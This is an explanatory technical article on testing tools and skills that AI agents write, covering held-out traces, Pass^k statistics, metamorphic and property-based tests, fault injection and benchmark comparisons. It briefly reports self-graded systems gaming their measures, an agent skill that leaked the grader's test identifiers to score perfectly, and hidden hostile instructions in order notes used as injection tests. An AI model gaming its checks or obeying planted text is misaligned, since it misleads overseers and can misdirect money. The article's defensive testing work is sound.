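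This happened in one of Google's tests, where a permission error ended the run. When Google had the agent only plan the same task, the plan showed that the agent hadn't considered the organisation's policies or the need for an administrator's approval. The live run had ended too early to reveal this. ITmedia reports that about half of Google's most important findings came from comparing the two kinds of run.

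A plan is a kind of self-report, so a good plan is weak evidence that the agent will act on it, but a bad plan is more informative. A tester of a written refund skill could ask the agent to plan a refund for an order paid partly by voucher, and see whether it intends to refund the full amount to the card. A pure program can't produce a plan, but a developer can get a similar result by replacing its payment and email functions with substitutes that only log what they receive.

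### Tests written by the tool's author

The agent that wrote the tool is the easiest source of tests, because it already has the traces and can write dozens of tests in a minute. But it bases the tests and the tool on the same understanding of the job. The agent that wrote the refund program left out voucher payments, and it would leave them out of its tests for the same reason.

A self-written test can also confirm an error. Suppose the agent adds a test for a jumper in the wrong size and works out the expected result by reading its own program. The test will then require the wrong reason, "damaged in transit", so it will pass until someone corrects the program. It is hard to say how often this happens, but nothing in the procedure prevents it.

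The same problem arises when the model that wrote a tool also judges it. In ASI, one model carried out the task, decided that it had succeeded, wrote the functions and judged the test run. If it misread the user's question the first time, it could easily misread it the same way again, and the wrong answer would count as a success both times.

Melnyk and Dai warn that a system that proposes changes and grades them itself will learn to game the measure. On Google's platform, a separate service does the grading, but the separation is incomplete. In the travel example, the coding agent that proposed the fix had also written the main criterion, with a developer's approval. By that criterion, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%.

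Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, advises reading the data before deciding what to test. He gave conversations from an apartment-letting assistant to Anthropic's tool for drafting success checks. The tool listed several possible failures and prompted him to pick one before he had read any of the conversations, so he had no way to know whether the failure it recommended ever occurred.

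Developers have found several ways to make a tool's tests more independent of the tool. Firerun's *Firebase's Agent Skills Now Start With a Failing Eval* (2026) reports that the team at Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, now writes the success criteria before the skill. The team then records how an agent fails without the skill, writes the skill to address those failures, and keeps a change only if the score rises. The team can't tailor the criteria to a skill that doesn't exist yet, but the skill may still end up fitting the criteria too closely, because the team keeps revising it against the same ones.

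Another approach is to use a reviewer that took no part in the work. Help Net Security's *Google open-sources the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (2026) describes a system in which fresh AI sessions, with no memory of the design discussion, look for faults in a design document before the agent writes any code. One session has to explain the design back, and if it gets the plan wrong, the document counts as ambiguous. The same arrangement would work for tests. A fresh session doesn't share the assumptions that built up in the author's conversation, although it may have the same blind spots if it runs on the same model. The reviewer also needs material beyond the source traces, such as the shop's payment rules or a sample of other orders.

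The case for self-written tests is that they take little effort to write and that many faults can be found without independent judgement. If a program crashes, calls a function that doesn't exist or returns nothing, the fault is real no matter who wrote the test. Few of the skills that Lin and colleagues examined came with any tests, so even a mediocre set would often be an improvement. ASI's results support this argument. The same model filled every role, yet the functions that passed its test raised the success rate on a benchmark with independent scoring. It probably helped that two of ASI's three conditions, the call to the new function and the change in the environment, can be checked without relying on the model's opinion. A failed self-written test is therefore a good reason to return a tool for revision, but a developer deciding whether to adopt the tool needs a test that the tool's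 author played no part in writing.

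## Held-out runs: testing on tasks the tool was not built from

A tester can withhold some traces from the agent that writes the tool, then run the finished tool on the tasks those traces record. If the shop had withheld a few dozen ordinary refunds, at least one of them would probably have exposed the refund program's copied reason. The traces also show what the agent did in each case, but someone should confirm that it was right before using it as the expected result.

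### Dividing the traces

All attempts at a task should go on the same side of the split between source traces and test traces, because some may be near-copies of others. If the agent failed to refund an order, then tried again and succeeded, the shop has two traces of one task. Shuffling the traces and setting aside every fifth one can put one of these among the source traces and the other in the test, which makes the held-out run a replay of a task the tool was built from.

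Similar tasks cause the same problem. T1, the travel-planning dataset that El Yadouni and Li analysed, contains 13,500 dialogues that follow a limited number of templates. Its makers split the data by template rather than by dialogue, assigning 15 of every 60 templates to training, 5 to validation and 40 to testing. A tool that had only learned the wording of its training templates would therefore have no advantage in the test.

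Which traces to hold out together depends on what the tester wants to show. To test whether the refund tool works for new customers, the tester should hold out every trace from some customers, because one person's traces may share an address, a payment method or a way of writing. To test whether the tool will work next month, the tester can build it from older traces and test it on newer ones, which is also how the shop would use it. Holding out a whole family of tasks, such as all refunds for lost parcels, shows how the tool handles a kind of case it was not built from.

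Piao and colleagues held out whole groups in several of their tests of written skills: new code repositories for bug fixing, new medical specialties for health questions and new families of data for scientific charts. The results don't clearly show that skills do worst where the new tasks are most different, and six benchmarks are too few to separate that effect from the other differences between them. The health benchmark, with its new specialties, was the only one on which every skill beat the agent without a skill. On a set of biology tasks, no existing method beat that agent.

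A split can also make the test tasks too different from the training tasks. *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, includes a task in its test set only if it shares at least one ability with a training task. If the traces contain nothing relevant to a task, failing it is little evidence of how well the agent learned from them. This rule suits comparisons of learning methods, but a team about to release a tool also needs some unfamiliar cases, to see whether the tool stops or continues anyway.

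If a developer uses held-out results to improve the tool, the tasks are no longer held out. Developers usually address this by dividing the tasks into three sets. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), which revises skills for medical agents, used 62 tasks to write revisions, 60 to choose the best version and 87 for the final test. The final test needs different tasks from those used to choose the version, because the highest score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Each of the four skills had only 13 to 27 tasks in its final test, so a single task could change the score on the smallest test by almost 8 points.

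Test material can also leak in if a developer uses all the traces to decide which values vary, and only then sets some aside for testing. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) describes an automatic check for leaks in the training data of a model that finds skills. The check stops the build if any of about 3,000 skills reserved for testing appears as the right answer to a training question, as one of the wrong answers, or as the starting point from which a language model invented a practice task. Leaks through invented tasks are probably the easiest to miss, because the reserved skill itself need not appear in them.

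### TraceCompiler and the missing branch

A tester who has only a few traces can't set many aside for testing. In leave-one-out testing, the tester builds the tool from all the traces but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each trace has been left out once. Each round is called a fold. El Yadouni and Li used a version of this method on *TraceCompiler*, in one of the few held-out tests of a compiled workflow.

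TraceCompiler is itself a skill that turns a group of similar traces into a workflow. Its main rule decides when one call has to come before another. When a call uses a value, such as an access token, in one of its arguments, the compiler records a dependency on an earlier call only if that call is the sole possible source of the value. It has to rule out the user's request, fixed settings, defaults in the function's schema and every other earlier call. If another source remains possible, it marks the dependency as "suspected" and leaves the order open.

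In the refund program, neither the payment nor the email uses data from the other, so this rule would find no dependency between them. It therefore wouldn't put the payment first, even though a business rule requires that order.

El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified, mechanical version of the rule on 15,775 known dependencies in T1. It found 94% of them, and 93% of those it reported were correct. However, the exclusions left about eight possible earlier calls on average, and the program chose the most recent. When it chose at random instead, only 40% were correct. The figures are therefore better evidence for choosing the most recent call than for the exclusions.

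El Yadouni and Li ran their held-out test in AppWorld, a simulator of everyday apps. The agent had to request money from someone through the payment app Venmo. It made 34 calls across three traces, about half of them to look up documentation. In one trace, it had to log in again with a corrected password. The compiled workflow needs 11 calls for the same three tasks (3, 3 and 5) if the user is already logged in.

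The agent had found the recipient in the Venmo friends list in two of the traces and in the phone's contacts in the third. The traces didn't show why, so the compiler left the choice to a language model at run time. In each fold, El Yadouni and Li held out one trace and let the workflow use only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two. AppWorld then ran seven checks on the final state.

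| Held-out task | Where the agent found the recipient in the other two traces | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Friends list and contacts | 7 of 7 |
| Task 2 | Friends list only | 1 of 7 |
| Task 3 | Friends list and contacts | 7 of 7 |

The recipient in task 2 wasn't in the friends list, and the workflow wasn't permitted to look anywhere else, so it escalated without sending a request. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although it is much better than asking a stranger for money. Overall, the workflow passed 15 of 21 checks, but "two tasks out of three" is a fairer summary because the checks come from only three runs, and the run that sent no request still passed one check.

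Even that result depends partly on the researchers' own work. They had no software for running compiled workflows, so they translated this one by hand into calls to the simulator. They also wrote rules specific to the wording of these requests to fill in the arguments and replace the choice that the compiler had left to a model. They describe restricting the ways of finding a recipient but don't mention recompiling the workflow from two traces, so the rest of the workflow seems to have come from all three. The test shows that a compiled workflow can work on a task outside its evidence, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

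In an earlier version of the paper, El Yadouni and Li claimed that the workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient. They withdrew the claim after running each one separately and finding that the phone's contacts alone were enough for all three tasks. Their first correction wrongly reported that the friends list worked for only one task, because their test program had searched without a name or page number and retrieved only the first page of friends. After they repaired the program, the friends list worked for two.

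A trace records the path the agent took, but other paths might have worked just as well. A workflow that looked only in the contacts would have differed from two of the three traces but still completed every task.

For another task, the compiler produced no workflow. The agent had used a to-do list to change a Spotify playlist, in 106 calls over three traces. In the exported traces, viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one all had the same name, and the song and playlist identifiers were missing. In all three, the agent had read the documentation for both adding and removing. The compiler couldn't determine which of the two the agent had done, so it stopped. That was right, but El Yadouni and Li don't report how often the compiler stops across AppWorld's 56 recurring tasks, and if it stopped on most of them, it would be safe but not very useful.

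### How much a clean record proves

Three tasks are plainly too few. To see how many would be enough, suppose that a tool fails on a fraction p of the tasks it will meet, and that the tester draws n of those tasks at random. The probability that all n runs succeed is

(1 − p)^n.

If this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the tester can rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

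p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the shortcut gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few runs). After 100 clean runs the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. For a shop that makes 10,000 refunds a year, a 3% limit means up to 300 wrong refunds, and a 0.3% limit means up to 30. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't establish that. One failure in 100 runs raises the limit to about 4.7%.

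The calculation applies only to the mix of tasks the tester sampled. If 2% of orders involve a voucher, a random sample of 100 orders has a 13% chance of containing none. The tester needs about 150 orders (3 divided by 0.02) to be 95% sure of including at least one. If the sample contains only card payments, the runs don't test whether the tool handles vouchers, however many of them are clean.

The runs also have to be independent. A hundred refunds for the same model of lamp will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than a hundred varied ones. Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a rough idea of how much less:

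effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any other results) to 1 (always the same). Suppose 100 test tasks come from five templates, with 20 tasks each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is 100 / 10.5, or about 10, so the limit after a clean record is about 26% rather than 3%. Testers rarely know ρ, and they can't estimate it from a clean record because it contains no failures. A cautious tester can count templates instead of tasks. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge this weakness in their figures for T1. The margins of error treat dependencies from the same template as independent, so they are too narrow.

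Repeating the same task answers a different question: how consistently a tool that relies on a model handles that one task. Pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, then

Pass^k = p^k.

A skill that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts, which is its Pass^8. To estimate Pass^k from n runs with c successes, the tester calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, for example, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of Pass^2 is 60%. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but it is the wrong measure for refunds, because the shop can't issue a refund several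 times and keep only the best attempt.

For a whole test set, the tester calculates Pass^k for each task and averages the results. This can separate skills with the same average success rate. Suppose one skill succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but their Pass^8 scores are 43% and 90%. The second skill is easier to repair because the developer can reliably reproduce its failure. A pure program doesn't need repeated runs, so its tester should use the runs for new tasks.

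### Three results that seem to disagree

Studies of skills that agents write for themselves seem to reach opposite conclusions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and office work, found that skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three agents wrote their own skills, all three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports an average fall of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark and concludes that self-generated skills bring no benefit.

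However, the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote these skills without traces. One session read the task, with instructions not to solve it, and wrote a skill. A separate session then tried to solve the task with that skill. This tests whether a model can write useful advice before it has any experience of the task.

Li and colleagues also read some of the runs with the largest differences. In 10 of 12 runs by the Codex and Gemini agents, the agent never opened the skill. These runs may not be typical, but the contents of an unopened skill can't explain their results. In another case, an agent relied on a statement in its skill that a 3D model used millimetres and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ten days later, the benchmark's developers changed the check to accept the answer based on millimetres as well.

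The clearest success came from a leak. The task was to stop a web page's contents from jumping around. The agent had written its skill in the grading environment, and the skill listed the faulty components and every identifier the test checked. It scored perfectly, while the human-written skill scored zero, but it would be no use on any other page.

Lin and colleagues tested their agent, MUSE-Autoskill, on tasks from the same benchmark. The agent first attempted each task without a skill, wrote a skill from a successful run, and then attempted the same task five more times. On the 47 tasks for which it produced a skill, its score rose from 74.9% to 85.2%. With skills written by people, it scored 81.2%. The researchers acknowledge that testing a skill on the task it was written from may overstate the gain.

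The agent had no usable run to learn from on the other 28 of the 75 tasks, so Lin and colleagues scored those tasks as zero. This gives an overall score of 53.4% with the agent's own skills, against 47.0% without skills. Their totals imply that the agent also scored zero on these 28 tasks without skills, so its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time. Skills written by people also helped on the 28 tasks, where the totals imply a score of about 24%.

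Neither group tested whether a skill made from one task works on another. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 180 tasks in 30 families. In each family, an agent writes skills from three learning tasks and revises them using test results. The researchers then freeze the skills and give the agent three new tasks. In one, the need for the skill is hidden inside a broader request. Another has a tempting shortcut that gives a wrong result, and the third requires several skills together.

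Across ten combinations of model and agent software, the new skills made almost no difference to success on the held-out tasks. The average success rate fell by 2.6 points when agents revised their skills only after failures, and rose by 0.4 points when they revised them after every attempt. Results on the learning tasks were often much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using skills it had revised after failures, went from 40.0% to 53.3% when it repeated the learning tasks, but fell from 35.6% to 32.2% on the held-out tasks. Each combination faced only 90 held-out tasks, so Gemini's fall amounts to three tasks, but the lack of an overall gain across the ten combinations is harder to attribute to chance.

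Agents did better on the new tasks when they received shortened traces of the learning tasks instead of skills. With the traces, they averaged 37.6%, about 3 points higher than with no help. Jiang and colleagues, in contrast, found that agents did better with distilled instructions than with traces. The results may differ because Lei and colleagues condensed their traces into structured summaries, which probably removed much of the clutter that a lightly cleaned trace still contains.

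| Study | What the skill's author had | Test tasks | Change from no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The task description, but no attempt | The same task | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues | One successful run | The same task | +10.3 points on 47 tasks |
| Lei and colleagues | Runs of three related tasks, with test results | New, deliberately harder tasks | −2.6 to +0.4 points on average |

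Differences between these tests explain most of the disagreement. A successful run contains information that a task description doesn't, which can explain why Lin and colleagues' skills helped while those in *SkillsBench* didn't. Repeating the same task also rewards details in the skill even if they don't apply to other tasks. The scores are not directly comparable, either. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that *SkillsBench* has replaced some tasks and altered others between versions, so a skill's effect is only meaningful relative to the no-skill score in the same study.

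In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from failed runs, without telling them that the runs had failed. The agents could then solve some of the tasks they had failed, but they rarely improved on held-out tasks, even after 800 practice tasks. Agents that learned from successful runs improved more on held-out tasks.

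The lessons failed to help partly because agents misread their failures. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". But when Zhao and colleagues removed every lesson that a person couldn't confirm as correct, the remaining lessons still didn't improve results on held-out tasks in four of five set-ups, compared with using no lessons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Confirming that each line of a skill is true therefore doesn't show that the skill will help with new tasks.

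*SkillEvolBench* made its new tasks deliberately difficult, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. Piao and colleagues tested skills on ordinary new tasks of the same kind, and most of the skills that had helped in training kept at least part of their gain. Even so, 10 of their 36 results on new tasks were worse than with no skill. They also had a language model score the finished skills by reading them. It put 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the held-out tests did, but it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, so developers still have to run the tests after making one.

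### When the agent has to find the skill

In all these tests, the agent received skills made for the job or for closely related ones. In a large library, it first has to find a suitable skill, and there may not be one. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 public skills and gave three models 84 *SkillsBench* tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. They ran each task three times per condition. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model early in the year, were:

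| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% |
| The same skills, but the agent chooses whether to load them | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

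Most of the loss came before the agent had to search. Opus loaded all the right skills in only 49% of runs when no others were available, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were added. When the task's own skills were unavailable, it loaded a skill in only 16% of runs. The remaining 3-point advantage is therefore an average over runs that mostly used no skill, and it is weak evidence of how much a general-purpose skill helps an agent that follows it.

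The other two models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower in that condition than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models spend effort on unhelpful instructions that a stronger model would ignore. Kimi's score fell nearly 14 points when it lost access to the task's own skills, while Opus's fell less than 2.

They also argue that the 55.4% is inflated. For a task about flood days at river stations, the benchmark's three skills contain the name of the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rejecting skills that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs, and by requiring contributors to write skills independently of the tasks. But a skill can pass these checks and still cover one narrow job so completely that success on that job is weak evidence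 of how well the skill will work on the next.

One response is to have the agent adapt the skills it finds to the task at hand. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that come without skills, searching the collection and adapting the results raised Opus's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Piao and colleagues kept only a guide to writing skills, which the agent uses to write a new skill for each task and then discards that skill. This method did best on all six of their benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, but unlike the other methods, it also let the agent check its work and retry once. With either approach, the tester has no finished skill to examine in advance and has to run the whole procedure, including the writing, on held-out tasks.

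## Generated variants and edge cases

Held-out traces contain only situations that have already come up. If none of the shop's recorded orders involved a voucher, no split of the traces can test how the refund tool handles one. A tester can fill such gaps with variants, which are copies of an existing task with something changed. A language model can propose dozens in a minute, but it is harder to know what the tool should do in each one, because there is no recorded result to compare with.

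### Six kinds of change

| What the tester changes | Example for the refund tool | How the tester knows the correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The customer returns a jumper in the wrong size, not a broken lamp | The shop's rules say which reason to record |
| The starting state | The shop refunded the order yesterday | The payment records must still show only one refund |
| A format | The customer writes the order number with spaces | The result must match the result without spaces |
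| Several linked requirements | The customer paid half by voucher and returns one of two lamps | Someone works out the split from the shop's rules |
| Another system's response | The payment service reports an error | The customer must not get an email promising the money |
| Text in the data | A note on the order says to refund 500 euros | The result must match the result without the note |

Differences in the starting state are easy to overlook because the customer's request stays the same. In all three source traces, the shop had not yet refunded the order. The agent never needed to check for an earlier refund, so the program will try to refund the order again if it runs twice.

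A tool can handle each of several linked requirements correctly on its own and still fail when they apply together. Suppose a customer buys two lamps for 40 euros each, pays half by card and half by voucher, and returns one lamp. If the shop splits refunds in the same proportion as the payment, 20 euros should go back to the card and 20 to the voucher. A tool with one rule for partial returns and another for vouchers could pass a test of each rule and still send all 40 euros to the card.

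### Comparing two runs

For some of these tests, the tester doesn't need to know the correct result in advance. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program on a source input and on follow-up inputs derived from it, then checks whether the results are related in the right way. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Chen. The required link between the results is a metamorphic relation. Here are four for the refund tool:

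- If the price and the payment both double, the refund doubles.
- If the customer writes the order number with spaces, nothing changes.
- If half the payment moves from the card to a voucher, the total refund stays the same and the card's share halves.
- If the photo shows an intact lamp instead of a broken one, the refund drops to zero.

The refund program violates the voucher and photo relations, which exposes two of its defects. The photo test catches the defect because it requires the result to change. A tool that ignores the photo would pass any number of tests that only require the result to stay the same.

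A relation can also hold between two wrong results. If the order system switches to cents, the program refunds 4,000 euros for a 40-euro lamp and 8,000 for an 80-euro lamp, so the refund still doubles as the relation requires.

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the method to file formats, checking whether a document-processing system's output changes unexpectedly when the input format changes. Comparing the wording of two replies makes little sense with agents, since the wording varies anyway. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares the final state instead. Two phrasings of a meeting request should both lead the agent to put the right meeting in the calendar, whatever steps it takes. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest changes tested. The test used only 20 tasks, and rewording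 alone may not explain the fall, because the changes also included irrelevant details and corrections partway through a request.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a similar way. The researchers paraphrased each task five times, changed data formats and parameter names, and gave each call to another system a 20% chance of failing. Most models did almost as well with the failures and new formats as without them. Paraphrases hurt performance more, and affected some models much more than others.

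These two studies concern agents that plan every step. A pure program can't adapt when a field called "total" is renamed "order_total", so format variants matter more for programs than the results for agents suggest. Paraphrases matter less, because the refund program receives only an order number.

### Properties that hold for every order

In a property-based test, the tester writes down rules that must hold for every valid input and lets the computer choose the inputs. This requires a generator, a function that builds a random but valid input through a series of random choices. A framework such as QuickCheck then runs the program on many such inputs. For the refund tool, the core of the test might look like this:

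```python
def random_order(rng):
    paid = rng.randint(2, 500)                  # euros
    voucher = rng.choice([0, paid // 2, paid])
    return Order(
        card=paid - voucher,
        voucher=voucher,
        reason=rng.choice(["damaged in transit", "wrong size", "not delivered"]),
        photo_shows_damage=rng.choice([True, False]),
        payment_service_works=rng.choice([True, False]),
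    )

def check(order):
    shop = SimulatedShop(order)
    refund_tool(order.id, shop)
    assert shop.refunded_to_card <= order.card
    assert shop.refunded_to_voucher <= order.voucher
    if order.reason == "damaged in transit" and not order.photo_shows_damage:
        assert shop.total_refunded == 0
    if shop.total_refunded > 0:
        assert shop.recorded_reason == order.reason
    else:
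        assert not shop.emailed_customer
```

On these orders, the refund program sends voucher money to the card, refunds intact lamps, records the wrong reason and emails customers whose payment failed. The checks would catch these four defects within a few dozen orders. The fifth defect, the assumption that amounts are in euros, would show up only if the tester used a simulated order system that reports amounts in cents.

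A tool that did nothing would pass every check above, so the tester also needs to check that the customer gets the full amount back whenever the claim is valid and the payment service works.

Two thirds of the generated orders involve a voucher, even if only 2% of the shop's real orders do. That makes the test good at finding the defect but useless for estimating how often customers will run into it.

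Coding agents can write generators well. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) compared agent-written generators with human-written ones on seven Java libraries. The agents' inputs reached more of the code's branches on six of the seven, with a statistically significant difference on four. However, the agents read the source code to see which inputs would reach each branch. The refund program has no voucher branch, so a generator based on its code would be unlikely to produce voucher orders. The order system's schema is a better starting point because it lists the payment methods the system accepts.

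Random testing on this scale suits pure programs. A written skill needs a model for every run, so testing it on a few hundred generated orders could cost more than the skill will save for some time.

### Faulty responses and hostile text

In fault injection, the tester deliberately makes another system fail or return bad data. *Guardian Agent Bench*, by Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), contains 580 scenarios from fields such as customer service and finance, and 182 of them include altered responses. The researchers used five kinds of alteration: error messages, missing data, several matches where the agent expects one, far too much data, and hostile instructions hidden in the text.

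After each alteration, a language model rewrites the list of calls that a correct agent would make. If a call fails or returns several matches, the new list omits only the calls that depend on its result. If the response is too long or contains hostile instructions, the list stays the same. By these rules, a refund tool that finds three orders matching a customer's description should ask which one the customer means before refunding any of them.

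When data is missing, a test has to judge the agent's reply as well as its tool calls. In one scenario, a customer asks for all recent orders, and the order system reports a total of five but returns only three, with some fields empty. A correct agent reports the three orders, mentions the discrepancy and invents nothing. The best combination of model and agent software scored 74.8% over all 580 scenarios. That average includes both normal and altered scenarios, so it doesn't show how well agents handle faults.

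Testers need to take particular care with timeouts when a tool moves money. In Gupta's benchmark, a timeout replaces the call, so the function never runs and the agent can safely retry. A real payment service can also time out after it has sent the money, and retrying then pays the customer twice. Testers need to try the refund tool with both kinds of timeout. In each case, the tool must check the payment service's records before it retries, and those records must show no more than one refund.

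Tools that pass data to a model should be tested with hostile text. The refund program never reads the notes on an order, so a note telling it to pay 500 euros has no effect, but an agent following a written refund skill might obey the note. The tester can run the same order with and without the hostile note and require the same refund. Another test should include a genuine note that ought to stop the refund, such as "replacement already sent", because otherwise an agent that ignores all notes would pass.

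### Skills on changed versions of their own tasks

In *VISE*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used variants to test whether written skills work beyond the tasks they were made for. They froze skills that each came from a single *SkillsBench* task.

The researchers then made 233 variants of 81 of the benchmark's tasks, each with its own grading program. In 81 variants they changed a format, such as a file path or field name. In 71 they replaced the data, such as the list of packages in a software audit. In the other 81 they changed several linked requirements. For example, in one original task the agent has to find the mass of the largest part in a 3D scan. In the variant, it first has to exclude parts made of unlisted materials and parts outside a certain region.

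The scores below are averages out of 100. Liu and colleagues evaluated each method twice on the original tasks, and the second column gives the difference between the two results.

| Source of the skills | Original tasks | Difference between evaluations | Format changed | Data changed | Linked requirements changed | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 41.70 | 8.08 | 40.56 | 44.66 | 38.50 | 41.09 |
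| Skill-Creator | 37.70 | 8.91 | 47.96 | 39.44 | 37.58 | 41.76 |
| SkillEvolver | 62.78 | 0.87 | 53.89 | 59.56 | 48.65 | 53.81 |
| SPARK | 38.78 | 4.30 | 44.05 | 39.77 | 42.66 | 42.26 |
| CoEvoSkills | 49.44 | 6.00 | 38.46 | 35.49 | 35.71 | 36.60 |
| Self-Refine | 60.46 | 0.16 | 60.21 | 63.08 | 52.92 | 58.55 |
| SkillLearn | 55.11 | 1.36 | 64.50 | 58.88 | 50.14 | 57.80 |
| TraceEvo | 61.82 | 3.87 | 62.11 | 64.39 | 50.69 | 58.84 |
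| SkillRevise | 57.57 | 0.28 | 58.27 | 54.88 | 50.01 | 54.36 |

Without a skill, the agent scored about 41 on both the original tasks and the variants, so the variants don't seem to be harder overall. But SkillEvolver scored 9 points lower on the variants than on the original tasks, and CoEvoSkills scored 13 points lower. CoEvoSkills revises its skills using feedback from the original task's success check, which may have tied them too closely to that task.

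The noise makes small differences hard to interpret. Scores from the two evaluations differed by 0.16 to 8.91 points, and even a small difference can hide changes on individual tasks. Self-Refine scored almost the same both times, with full marks on 50 tasks in each evaluation, but nine tasks lost full marks the second time and nine others gained them.

Gains over the agent without a skill are steadier than raw scores. CoEvoSkills' score fell by 6 points between the two evaluations, but its gain was 10.2 points in the first and 10.0 in the second. On the variants, the agent scored about 5 points lower with CoEvoSkills' skills than without a skill, and SkillEvolver's gain shrank from about 25 points to 12. Retention, Piao and colleagues' measure of this change in gain, is roughly −15 for CoEvoSkills and −13 for SkillEvolver.

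The most harmful type of change varied by method. New data hurt CoEvoSkills most, and its skills lowered the agent's score by 9.5 points on those variants. Self-Refine, SkillLearn, TraceEvo and SkillRevise scored lowest when linked requirements changed. The agent without a skill also scored lowest on those variants, so the low scores partly reflect harder tasks.

Liu and colleagues then revised skills by comparing each skill's instructions with the code of its accompanying scripts. This raised the success rate on the variants from 46–49% to 61–67%, depending on the method. Linked requirements remained the hardest kind of change for every method.

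### Building a program from variants

Variants can also help an agent write a better tool in the first place. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes neuro-symbolic policy iteration, a method that turns desktop work into programs. The order of steps, the loops and the branches are ordinary code. The program calls a model only to find things on the screen, such as the File menu, or to check a condition, such as whether a slide is blue.

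The method starts from one trace, successful or not. A model converts the trace into a program, replacing screen coordinates with descriptions and task values with parameters. The system runs the program up to five times, and two judges assess each run. One inspects the final state of the computer, for example by reading saved files. The other works from descriptions of what changed on the screen at each step. The model that writes those descriptions isn't given the purpose of the step, so it can't mistake an attempt to save a file for a saved file.

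If a run fails, an agent tries to finish the task from that point. A coding model then rewrites the program, using the judges' findings and a summary of what the agent did. In one task, the program had to turn every slide in a presentation blue. It pressed Ctrl+A to select all the slides, but the shortcut had no effect, so only the first slide changed. The rewritten program edited the presentation file directly and worked in all three runs.

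Suh and colleagues tested generalisation on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. For each task, a model proposed up to three variants with new values in the request, such as a different date or file name, and up to three with a new starting state, such as a closed document, a dialog box in the way or old values in the output file. The system learned only from these variants. The researchers then froze the program and ran it three times on the held-out original task.

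They compared the method with AutoRPA, an earlier system that also turns an agent's work into scripts, on the same variants. With changed values, the new method's programs succeeded in all three runs (Pass^3) on 55.0% of the original tasks, compared with 37.5% for AutoRPA, a difference of seven tasks out of 40. With changed starting states, the figures were 60.0% and 51.4%, a difference of three tasks out of 35.

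The smaller margin could easily be luck. AutoRPA also had to work without the task templates, parameter lists and benchmark feedback that its original version uses. Since both systems learned from variants, the comparison doesn't show how much the variants contributed. The programs' code provides more direct evidence. Programs that read changing values from the request transferred to the original task much more often than those that kept values from the variants.

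The judges were a weak point. Suh and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmark's across four combinations of model and benchmark, counting a program as reliable if it succeeded in all three runs. The judges rejected 69% to 94% of the unreliable programs but accepted only 11% to 40% of the reliable ones, which the researchers call conservative. But 23% to 58% of the programs the judges accepted were unreliable, so their approval alone would be a poor test for accepting a program.

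### Consistent but wrong

Suh and colleagues also built programs for 361 OSWorld tasks and tested each one on the task it came from. With Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Method | Success in one run | Success in all three runs (Pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that plans every step | 74.1% | 68.4% |
| Program with revisions | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| Program without revisions | 46.7% | 45.2% |

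The revised programs were more consistent than the agent but slightly less likely to succeed in a single run. Their two scores are so close that they must have failed every attempt on at least 25% of the tasks, compared with at most 23% for the agent. The unrevised programs were nearly as consistent but were wrong more than half the time.

A high Pass^3 relative to the one-run score shows that a tool behaves consistently, which is useful only if it behaves correctly. Rerunning a failed program rarely helps, whereas an agent may succeed on the second attempt.

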